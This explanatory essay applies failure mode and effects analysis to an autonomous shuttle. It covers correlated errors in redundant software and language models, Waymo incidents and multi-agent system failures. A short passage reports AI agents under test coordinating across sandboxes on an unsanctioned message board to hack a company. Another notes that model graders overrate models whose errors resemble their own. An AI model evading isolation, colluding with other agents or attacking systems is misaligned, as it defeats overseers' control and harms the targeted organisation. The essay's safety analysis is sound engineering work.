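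## Correlated errors across models and redundant channels

The shuttle's team rated the severity of a camera miss at 7 instead of 10 because it counted on the lidar detector as a safeguard. The rating makes sense only if the lidar detector usually finds the people the camera misses. The team knows how often each detector misses a pedestrian, but it has never measured how often the lidar detector finds one the camera missed.

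### How a worksheet comes to assume independence

The single-failure assumption lets the analyst ignore a second miss. If a careful team adds a row for a miss by both detectors, it has to give that row an occurrence score. The team has a miss rate for each detector from separate sets of tests, so it is likely to multiply the two rates, as if the detectors erred independently.

The assumption that redundant components fail independently comes from hardware, where it often works. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains that hardware designers assume their components share no design faults and fail mainly because each degrades separately. Software instead fails on particular inputs, and an input that causes one program to fail may well cause another to fail.

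### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee studied N-version programming, in which several programmers or teams write the same program separately. The system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's output. Supporters of the technique hoped that people who worked apart would make different mistakes.

The model starts from all the programs that programmers might write to one specification. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it. The chance that a randomly chosen program fails on an input drawn at random from those that arise in use is *p*, the average of *θ* over those inputs.

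Now suppose someone picks two programs separately. On any one input, the choice of the first has no effect on the choice of the second, so both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². The chance that both fail in use is the average of *θ*² over the inputs. The variance of *θ*, written *σ*², is the average of *θ*² minus the square of the average, so:

P(both fail) = *p*² + *σ*²

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. The model assumes that developers don't copy each other's work, so the programs fail together only because some inputs are harder than others.

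Suppose that 1 per cent of the pedestrians the shuttle meets are hard to detect, and that each of two detectors misses half of these but only one in ten thousand of the rest. Each detector's average miss rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051, or about one pedestrian in 196. Multiplying the two average rates gives 0.000026, or one joint miss in about 38,000 pedestrians. The true joint miss rate is 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0025, or one in 400, which is about 96 times higher than that estimate.

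The second detector therefore only halves the number of missed pedestrians, although the team expected it to catch all but one in 196 of the camera's misses. The team averaged each detector's miss rate over conditions and then multiplied the averages, when it should have multiplied the rates within each condition and then averaged.

Correlated failures can undermine redundancy even when each version rarely fails. Eckhardt and Lee analysed an assumed distribution in which a single version failed on about one input in 5,000 and no input caused more than 10 per cent of the versions to fail. A majority vote among five versions cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, but would have cut it more than a hundred thousandfold if the versions had failed independently. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen versions, compared with five under independence.

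Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60 per cent of all possible versions fail on some input, a single version chosen at random fails on it 60 per cent of the time, but a majority of three fails 65 per cent of the time and a majority of five 68 per cent.

### Detectors that find different things hard

The formula assumes that both programs come from the same population, which would fit two camera detectors better than a camera and a lidar. Different kinds of detector each have their own *θ*, and the covariance between the two *θ* values replaces the variance. The covariance is positive if the same pedestrians are hard for both, and it can be negative if they are not.

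The table uses the same miss rates as the example, with 1 per cent of pedestrians hard for each detector, and varies only how many of those hard cases the detectors share.

| Hard cases that the detectors share | Chance that both miss a pedestrian | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 in 400 | 96 times higher |
| One in ten | 1 in 4,000 | 10 times higher |
| None | 1 in 990,000 | 26 times lower |

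Low sun interferes with a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light, so the shuttle's team had a good reason to pair them. But the middle row shows that even if the two detectors have different weaknesses nine times out of ten, the remaining tenth accounts for almost all the risk.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how *θ* varies in practice. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nancy Leveson also objects to using FMEA for safety.

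Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The instructors told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered questions by email to avoid accidentally giving anyone extra information. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program.

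The researchers ran all 27 programs on a million further random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program that had already passed several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 such cases would have been expected. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

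The programmers' mistakes help explain why. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because a computer stores numbers with limited precision. More than one checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and the common faults appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

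Redundancy still helped. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gave an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a majority of three, an improvement of about 17 times. With the same individual failure rates, independent errors would have reduced the three-program rate to about 0.000001, an improvement of more than 600 times.

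### The dispute over the result

The reply answered criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). As Knight and Leveson quote them, the critics called the programming process "casual", considered 200 acceptance tests too few, and thought the problem too small to allow much variety. They conjectured that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment, in which the 82 faults found in six versions before acceptance included only one identical pair.

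Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test independence, because a voter compares outputs. Many of the faults behind the joint failures in their programs looked unrelated and were sometimes in very different parts of the code. They also noted that their programs failed less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, but conceded that one of these comparisons might be unfair because the test cases in that UCLA experiment may have been chosen for difficulty.

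The best evidence on whether program versions fail independently is a repeat experiment. A group led by Eckhardt collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities and reported it in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part, and the programmers followed a process close to the one UCLA recommended. According to Knight and Leveson, this group also rejected independence. Majority voting among three versions failed on 0.02 per cent of inputs, compared with 0.6 per cent for a single version.

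The critics' conjecture about a stricter process could still be partly right, since nobody had compared two processes on the same problem. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their application, and they did not advise against redundant software. Both experiments used small programs written by students, and neither shows how strongly errors would be correlated in a large system.

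### Correlated errors in language models

Language models have revived interest in N-version programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, notes that writing *N* versions used to cost about *N* times as much as writing one, and that people have begun to experiment with many versions now that models write programs cheaply. Several models can also answer the same question and vote, or one can check another's work. Whether this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

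In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Models that are usually right agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the researchers measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
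|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Part of this excess may come from the questions. The chance figures assume every wrong option is equally tempting, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the right one.

They then used regression to find which pairs agreed most. On HuggingFace, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while raising either model's accuracy by one standard deviation went with about 5.5 points more agreement, and raising both added a further 2.6. More accurate models therefore tended to make the same errors even when different companies had built them. These factors explained between a third and two thirds of the variation among pairs.

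The shuttle's team needs to know how often both models are wrong, which agreement among wrong answers does not measure. Such agreement matters more to someone who takes a vote among three language models, since two identical wrong answers will outvote a correct one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions and builds on an older one called error consistency. Suppose two models are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they would match on 82 per cent. If they are instead both right on 85 per cent and both wrong on 5 per cent, they match on 90 per cent. Error consistency is the excess of the observed match rate over the rate expected by chance, divided by the largest possible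 excess, which here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' CAPA measure counts them as disagreement and also uses the probability each model gives to each option. CAPA would be about 0.33 for the two models in the example if they were certain of their answers, the questions had four options, and the models chose the same wrong option in half the cases where both were wrong. A CAPA of zero means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

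Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both benchmarks, the more accurate groups had more similar errors. They doubted that this was because better models get only the hard questions wrong, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, but its cause remains unclear.

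A model is a weaker checker when it shares errors with the model it checks. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the free-text answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

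Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If each employer ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the gap is not all error, but it shows that using different models can add little to using one, because they often reject the same applicants.

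Both studies relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Neither tested object detectors, so their figures cannot be used in the shuttle's worksheet. But they are evidence that buying the second model from a different company is not enough to make its errors independent.

### Two vehicles and one towed truck

If the two models are identical, the second adds no protection. A given version either fails on an input or does not, so *θ* is always 0 or 1 and *θ*² equals *θ*. The chance that both copies fail is then *p*, the same as for one.

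Something close to this happened in Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator by the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes a tow truck pulling a pickup truck backwards along a shared turn lane. The pickup's front wheels, now at the back, were turned to one side, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo vehicle came up behind it in that lane, wrongly predicted its movement and hit it. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup.

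Nobody was injured, and both impacts were at low relative speed. Waymo added in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that neither Waymo vehicle was carrying riders and that the mismatch between the directions of the tow truck and the pickup caused the wrong prediction. The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

Waymo called such a towing arrangement exceptionally rare, and an FMEA team would reasonably have given it a low occurrence score. That score would describe how often one vehicle meets such a truck, not how likely a second collision is after the first, while the same truck is still on the road and other vehicles nearby are running the same software. The second figure also matters for a worksheet that covers the fleet, and it may be thousands of times higher.

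The case shows only how a shared error can repeat. The two vehicles were not redundant channels, since neither was there to protect the other, and they did not influence each other as the vehicles in the next section do. Identical software also made the repair easier. Waymo updated every affected vehicle between 20 December and 12 January, whereas a fleet with four different prediction models might have needed four investigations.

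### Common cause analysis

Engineers already have a method for failures that several parts share. They call it common cause analysis, or dependent failure analysis when it also covers one part's failure setting off another's. VDA recommends it for risks that analysts might miss by examining functions one at a time, and sets out six steps, which the shuttle's team could apply to its two detectors as follows:

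1. Describe the functions and how they connect. The team draws both detectors with their sensors, computers, cables and power supply.
2. Look for causes that could affect both. VDA suggests searching the electronics, the software architecture, the development process and the tools. The team finds that one power converter feeds both detectors and that both use the same clock.
3. Work through failure scenarios, such as a loss of power, a faulty communication bus or wrong data from a shared sensor.
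4. Assess the effects. Without the converter, the shuttle loses both detectors at once while it is moving.
5. Check whether the existing protection would work. The lidar detector cannot stand in for the camera here, because it has lost power too.
6. Plan changes, such as a second converter or a controlled stop when the voltage drops.

This works well for hardware because the shared part is on a diagram, an engineer can separate it, and a technician can confirm the separation by disconnecting one converter and checking that the other detector keeps running. Even so, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft crash in which one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

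### When the shared cause is data or a hard input

The search of the development process can find shared training data, which does not appear on a wiring diagram. Suppose people labelled the lidar detector's training data by looking at the matching camera images. Anyone they failed to notice in a dark image went unlabelled in both datasets, so both detectors learned to ignore such people. An analyst would uncover this by asking who labelled each dataset and from which source. Confirming it is harder than disconnecting a converter, because the team would have to relabel the data, retrain a detector and test both again. If a supplier built one of the detectors, the team may not be able to find out what it was trained on.

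Shared causes are even harder to find when they lie in the input. A person in a dark, wet coat on a rainy night gives the camera little contrast and may reflect little of the lidar's light. The two detectors could have separate power, code, developers and data and still both miss the person. VDA lists environmental influences, such as temperature and vibration, among the things an analyst should know, so a team can extend the search to weather and clothing. The team cannot remove a shared cause outside the vehicle, but it can add a sensor that works differently, such as radar or a thermal camera, or slow the shuttle on dark, wet nights.

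VDA also notes that the method takes a lot of time to find every common cause in heavily connected software, that its results depend partly on the analysts' judgement when dependencies are undocumented, and that a static analysis can miss causes that arise only while the software runs.

The team can get around some of these limits by counting joint misses directly. In recorded drives with 10,000 pedestrians, the expected number of joint misses is 0.26 if the detectors' errors are independent and about 25 in the example with shared hard cases. That difference is large enough to see without a statistical test. But people must mark the pedestrians by hand. A test that flags only disagreements between the two detectors would take less work, but it would overlook every pedestrian that both missed.

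Counting joint misses can reveal a strong correlation but cannot rule out a weak one. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that joint misses happen less than once in a million pedestrians, the team would need about three million pedestrians with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly argued that, for aircraft software, no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates it requires. Further debugging may not help either. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses how testing can make each version more reliable while making the versions more alike.

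Once the team has counted joint misses, the correction to the worksheet is small. In the example, the lidar detector misses 49 per cent of the people the camera misses. A safeguard that fails about half the time it is needed does not justify a severity of 7, so the team should change the rating to 10, which raises the row's score from 210 to 300. The team could also add a separate row for a miss by both detectors, as the versions of FMEA that allow multiple failures do.

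## Interactions among many agents or vehicles

The shuttle's worksheet describes a single shuttle. A company that runs a hundred of them also has to consider how they affect one another, because a group can fail even when each member behaves acceptably alone. Many members may need the same limited resource at once, react badly to one another's outputs, or coordinate in ways that nobody planned. These failures can happen without a shared error like the one that led two Waymo vehicles to hit the same towed truck.

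### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn to cross. A taxi may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it should go. Waymo's taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many requests for confirmation arrived close together and created a backlog.

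Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for assistance began to rise far above their usual number, assistants took longer to answer, and some taxis waited at dark junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

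In those eleven hours the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent ended with the taxi driving on by itself. Waymo says that some of the stops were due to congestion or other drivers' behaviour rather than dark lights.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on the city. A disabled Waymo taxi held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but warned that its records were not designed to measure this and that the power cut caused many of the day's problems by itself.

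Each taxi's request was a reasonable precaution. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage did not look like a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure". Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular vehicles first. He suggests that freeing vehicles in the right order is difficult for a system that treats each one as independent.

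### A queue at the shuttle's assistance centre

Suppose the shuttle's company now runs 120 shuttles on city streets, with eight operators in its remote assistance centre. Each shuttle sends one help request an hour on average, and each request takes an operator two minutes. The 120 requests an hour therefore keep four operators busy on average.

Call centres estimate their staffing with the Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators. Let *N* be the number of operators and *A* the average number that the requests would keep busy. If *B* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*), then:

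P(a request has to wait) = *B* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)! + *B*)

With *N* = 8 and *A* = 4, *B* is 3.25 and the other terms add up to 51.8, so about 6 per cent of requests have to wait. Only 0.8 per cent wait more than a minute, so the centre nearly always meets the worksheet's 60-second requirement.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but in a power cut they don't. Suppose each shuttle now reaches an unlit traffic light after every ten minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. If no shuttle had to wait, the fleet would send ten requests a minute, but eight operators can answer only four. The queue grows until only 40 shuttles are driving, which together send four requests a minute. At that point eight shuttles are receiving help and 72 are waiting.

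| Situation | Shuttles | Operators | Average wait | Shuttles stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 120 | 8 | 2 seconds | 4 |
| Power cut | 40 | 8 | 20 seconds | 8 |
| Power cut | 120 | 8 | 18 minutes | 80 |

The shuttles behave identically in both power cuts. A company that had been through a power cut with 40 shuttles would have had little reason to worry about the next one.

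Extra staff would help, but the larger fleet would need at least 20 operators. Goodall estimates that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But in his more extreme example, where a government lockdown stops every vehicle on the road in Boston, about 147,000 vehicles would need help at the same time.

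In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) developed a way to staff a centre whose requests arrive in large batches. Their main example is a vehicle whose request creates tasks for many operators, but they note that disasters also produce batches.

The shuttle calculation is hard to repeat for a real fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, with about 70 assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time. But Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies a US senator questioned, including Waymo, disclosed how often assistants step in. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a Waymo manager told city supervisors the company analyses demand in detail and can add assistants as demand rises. The company would not say how many extra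 staff it had hired for surges.

### Agents that react to one another

A group of vehicles can also get stuck without running out of a shared resource. At a four-way stop, drivers who arrive together give way to the vehicle on their right. If four shuttles arrive from four directions at the same moment, each gives way to the next and none moves, although every planner has obeyed the rule. Human drivers solve this by waving someone through, but the shuttles have no equivalent.

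Software built from several language models has more ways to go wrong because the models exchange whole messages. Each model acts as an agent with its own role, such as planning a program, writing it or testing it. Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied why these systems fail by collecting traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did during a task. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that they collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building such systems. Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 modes in three categories: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the finished task.

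*ToMAS* (2026) reads the study as tracing most failures to specification and coordination rather than to weaknesses in the underlying models. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes its conclusion that better models will not be enough, because a badly organised group of capable members can still fail. But misalignment between agents is only one of the three failure categories. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied the same categories to its own agents' runs, puts its share at 32.3 per cent.

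Even that share may overstate how many of the failures are emergent. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists the modes in this category, which include withholding information, ignoring another agent's contribution and restarting a conversation without its context. An analyst could enter most of these in an ordinary worksheet as failures of one agent at an interface, and the 14 modes would make a useful checklist.

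The categories also describe what happened in a run, but not whether it caused the failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, one model repeated steps in 71 per cent of its failed runs but also in 59 per cent of its successful ones. Wrong verification distinguished the two much better, occurring in 66 per cent of the same model's failed runs and 14 per cent of its successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined only runs that ended in wrong answers, so it can't make this comparison. It allows several labels per run because several causes often interact.

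*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases closer to emergent failure, in groups of agents that estimated probabilities. In one group, the agents criticised one another's views, and pressure to agree eliminated a correct minority view. No single criticism need have been a mistake, since the agents' task was to criticise. In another group, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A third group sought consensus and settled near a midpoint, a behaviour that did not fit any one of the 14 modes.

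These differences matter for FMEA because they came from how the designers had connected the agents. The same paper describes predicting a group's likely failure modes from its specification alone as feasible, though only at the level of detail of its own experiment. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) similarly uses the pattern of connections, such as a central coordinator or a shared pool of messages, to diagnose failures. If such predictions prove accurate, an analyst could write FMEA rows for a pattern of connections before anyone runs the agents. Designers can also avoid the problem by using a simpler system, which *ToMAS* notes generally does better than a group of agents with the same budget.

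### Agents that coordinate without a plan

Over several days in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, published under the same title, about 1,200 agents used the board, each working in a separate sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it.

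The incident is a less clear example than the power cut of a group causing harm though each member behaves acceptably, because an agent that takes part in an attack is behaving unacceptably whatever the others do. But testing one agent at a time could not have revealed how hundreds of them would work together.

### What a worksheet for the whole group would need

The shuttle's worksheet already lists "all operators busy" as a cause of an unanswered request. The listed effect is one shuttle blocking one lane, so the row has the lowest score in the table. The row is accurate for one shuttle, but to describe the power cut, the team would need a row for all the shuttles and operators together, with a function defined for the whole group.

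| Group and its function | Failure mode | Effect on the group | What a worksheet for one member has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttles and operators: every stopped shuttle gets an answer within 60 seconds, however many ask | Requests arrive faster than operators can answer them | Two thirds of the fleet stands still, some of it in junctions | "No answer", with one blocked lane |
| Shuttles at a four-way stop: one shuttle at a time crosses, and one always can | No shuttle crosses | The junction stays blocked until an operator intervenes | Nothing, since each planner obeys the rule |
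| Agents under test: each agent works alone | Agents exchange messages | Agents can divide up a task that testers expected each to attempt alone | A message leaves one sandbox, which does no harm if no other agent reads it |

FMEA does not forbid such rows, since the analyst chooses what counts as a part. The overload was also foreseeable. Smith writes that he and his co-author Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that accounts for overwhelmed remote assistants. Waymo's repairs are much like the safeguards an analyst would have derived from a fleet-level row. The company now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise, and it can mark a region as blacked out so that its taxis send fewer requests. A fleet-level FMEA could probably have found the power-cut failure.

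Scoring the row would have been harder. Earlier power cuts had gone well, so the record would have supported a low occurrence score. The severity depends on the size of the fleet. In a model of the queue, the shuttle company's eight operators can handle up to 48 shuttles during a power cut, and the queue grows quickly beyond that. The team would have to recalculate this limit whenever the company bought shuttles or hired staff. Similarly, SFMTA asked the state regulator for emergency planning requirements that scale with fleet size, because systemic risk rises with the number of vehicles.

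The FMEA row would also have to describe the overload in general terms. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo vehicles got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED. A row that listed dark traffic lights as the only cause would not have led anyone to anticipate this blockage.

Even a worksheet for the whole fleet would cover only the company's own vehicles, not the ambulance or the fleets of other companies that San Francisco expects to arrive. The city could analyse all of them together, but SFMTA says Waymo's confidentiality claims keep it from learning where the taxis stopped and for how long.

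Unplanned coordination makes it even harder to choose which groups of agents to analyze. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 pairs and many more groups of three or more, so no team could write a row for each. A single row for the isolation between sandboxes covers them all, and the analyst can easily write its failure mode by negating the requirement that each agent works alone. A top-down method such as STPA would also have to identify that requirement. But to fill in the effect column, the analyst must know what the agents might do together once they can communicate, and tests on separate agents do not show this.

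## Extensions of FMEA for interfaces, multiple failures and dynamic behaviour

The shuttle's worksheet lacks several rows that are easy to write once somebody has thought of them, such as one for the whole fleet's queue of help requests. Some extensions of FMEA make analysts more likely to think of such rows by prompting them with more questions. Others use a program to work out effects that are too numerous or complicated to trace by hand.

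### Interfaces

An interface matrix is a grid that lists every part of the system along the top and down the side. For each cell, the analyst identifies what one part passes to the other, such as data, power, heat or movement. Each exchange then gets its own worksheet row, which lists its function and the ways that function can fail.

The shuttle's six parts give 30 cells, leaving out the diagonal. Six of them represent data connections, and a careful analyst would probably have written those rows anyway. The matrix helps more with parts that have no data connection. The cell from the brake controller to the camera detector makes the analyst consider whether braking affects the camera. It does, because braking tilts the shuttle's nose down, and this makes the shuttle lose sight of the pedestrian at the top of the hill. The grid takes little time to fill in for six parts, but a system with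 100 parts has 9,900 cells.

FMEA rows for exchanged data need failure modes that suit software. For design review based on failure mode (DRBFM), a method for examining changes to a design, VDA suggests failure modes that include breaches of an interface contract, inconsistent data, and race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The team starts from a description of the change and the interface documents, and lists failure modes with their causes, effects and countermeasures. VDA estimates that a review takes about an hour for one or two changes and 90 to 150 minutes for two to four. Replacing the camera detector's model would be a good time for such a review, though the team would still need measurements of the detector's errors on half-hidden pedestrians.

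*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) provides a set of questions for exchanges between people and AI systems. The analyst draws the steps the person and the AI system each take, marks every point where one passes information to the other, and asks six questions about the AI system's output. The questions also suit the planner, which uses the detectors' output much as a person might.

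| Topic | Question about the output | Example from the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output, for each kind of input? | Are positions as good for half-hidden pedestrians as for visible ones? |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | Do the misses happen in low sun? |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Does the shuttle propose the same way around the same parked lorry? |
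| Stability | Can a small change in the input change the output a lot? | Does a pedestrian behind a fence flicker in and out of the list? |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle and report confidence? | Does the planner treat a score as a probability? |
| Robustness | Does performance fall gradually near the limits of the design conditions? | What happens in fog thicker than any in the test drives? |

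A second set of questions covers whether the person uses, misuses, abuses or disuses the output. Larwood and colleagues give the example of an invented air traffic control system that recommends landing sequences. One failure mode is a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. The controller may then start ignoring the system (disuse) or follow its advice without understanding it (misuse). They also trace the failure to possible causes, such as data near the limits of the design conditions.

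For the shuttle's remote assistance centre, the worksheet lists only one failure mode, "no answer". These questions would add another, in which an operator approves the shuttle's proposed route without looking at the images. That could do much more harm than a blocked lane. Larwood and colleagues don't claim their list is exhaustive, and they offer no fixed procedure for tracing failures through the system. They also did not test whether the questions help analysts find more failures.

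### Simulating failures

Analysts can also build a model of the system, insert faults and simulate the effects. *Qualitative Order of Magnitude Energy-Flow-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* (2014) describes a program that first simulates the system with no failed components in its expected operating conditions, and then with faults. A separate model of the system's functions converts each result into one of four states: achieved, failed, inoperative or unexpected behaviour.

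Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, tried this on an electric bicycle's motor control system. They inserted 13 faults into a simulation, one at a time, and the results differed from the controller designer's predictions for five of them. For example, when the controller's output stuck at a constant value, the designer expected the motor to accelerate until it reached an electrical equilibrium. In the simulation, the bicycle reached about 40 kilometres per hour, above the legal limit of 25, and also slowed sharply without any command from the rider.

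One of the five surprises came from a bug in the simulation, which stopped when it received an invalid sensor value. The study also relied on a single designer's predictions. Still, the exercise led the designer to consider battery and inverter faults that the design work had not covered. Bombarda and colleagues estimate that the exercise took about six months, much of it spent learning about the bicycle, so a manufacturer's own engineers might need less time.

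The tool can insert several faults at once if they affect different signals. Two faults on the same signal required a workaround, as did one source of electrical noise that affected several cables. The noise limitation matters for redundant systems, where one disturbance can affect both channels.

### Choosing which failures to combine

Price and Taylor argued in *Multiple Fault Diagnosis from FMEA* that automation makes it practical to simulate more than one failure at a time. But simulating every combination would produce more results than engineers could read and act on, so in *Automated multiple failure FMEA* (2002) they used approximate failure rates to select the most likely combinations.

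Suppose 10 of the 100 failure modes in a 20-component system are much more common than the rest, and each belongs to a different component. An analyst who kept only pairs of common failures would have 45 pairs to review instead of 4,750. At ten minutes each, the 45 pairs would take a working day. But selecting by likelihood can leave out a rare pair with a severe effect, or a pair whose shared cause makes it more common than it would be if the two failures were independent.

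Walker, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Semi-Automatic FMEA supporting complex systems with combinations and sequences of failures*, avoid most of this selection by working backwards from a system failure. Engineers use short logical expressions to describe how each component's output can go wrong. A pump, for example, delivers nothing if it has no power, breaks, is blocked or receives no fluid. The program, HiP-HOPS, traces the system failure back through the connections between components to build a fault tree. It then finds the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that cause the system failure, and arranges them in an FMEA table.

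The table can include parts that would appear harmless in an ordinary worksheet. In one example from Walker and colleagues, failures C and D have no effect alone but together cause a system failure. The researchers say their program typically takes seconds for systems with hundreds of components. Engineers still have to write the expressions, but they can reuse them for similar parts.

### A pair of brake failures in the shuttle

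The shuttle's worksheet lists a separate emergency brake as a safeguard against weak brake pressure, but it has no row for the emergency brake. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 18 kilometres per hour when its planner requests a full stop for a person six metres ahead. The main brakes normally decelerate it at 5 metres per second squared. With weak pressure, they decelerate it at only 1 metre per second squared until the emergency brake takes over after half a second and decelerates it at 5 metres per second squared.

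| Main brakes | Emergency brake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Working | Stops after 2.5 m |
| Working | Jammed | Stops after 2.5 m |
| Weak | Working | Stops after 4.4 m |
| Weak | Jammed | Would need 12.5 m, so hits the person at about 13 km/h |

Working backwards, the analyst finds that the shuttle fails to stop if the main brakes are weak and either the emergency brake has jammed or the check that triggers it has failed. The analyst can add a row for each of these two pairs of failures.

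Analysts can also replace the occurrence scores with failure rates, an approach called probabilistic FMEA. Suppose each brake fails independently about once in 20,000 hours of driving, and each of the company's 120 shuttles drives 3,000 hours a year. Weak pressure becomes apparent the next time the shuttle brakes hard, but a jammed emergency brake goes unnoticed until someone tests it.

If technicians test the emergency brake once a year, it is jammed about 7 per cent of the time on average. A shuttle then has weak main brakes and no emergency brake about once in 280,000 hours, which is more than once a year across the fleet. If they test it every morning, or once per ten hours of driving, this happens about once in 80 million hours, or once in 220 years for the fleet. A worksheet that covers only single failures gives the team little reason to choose the daily test.

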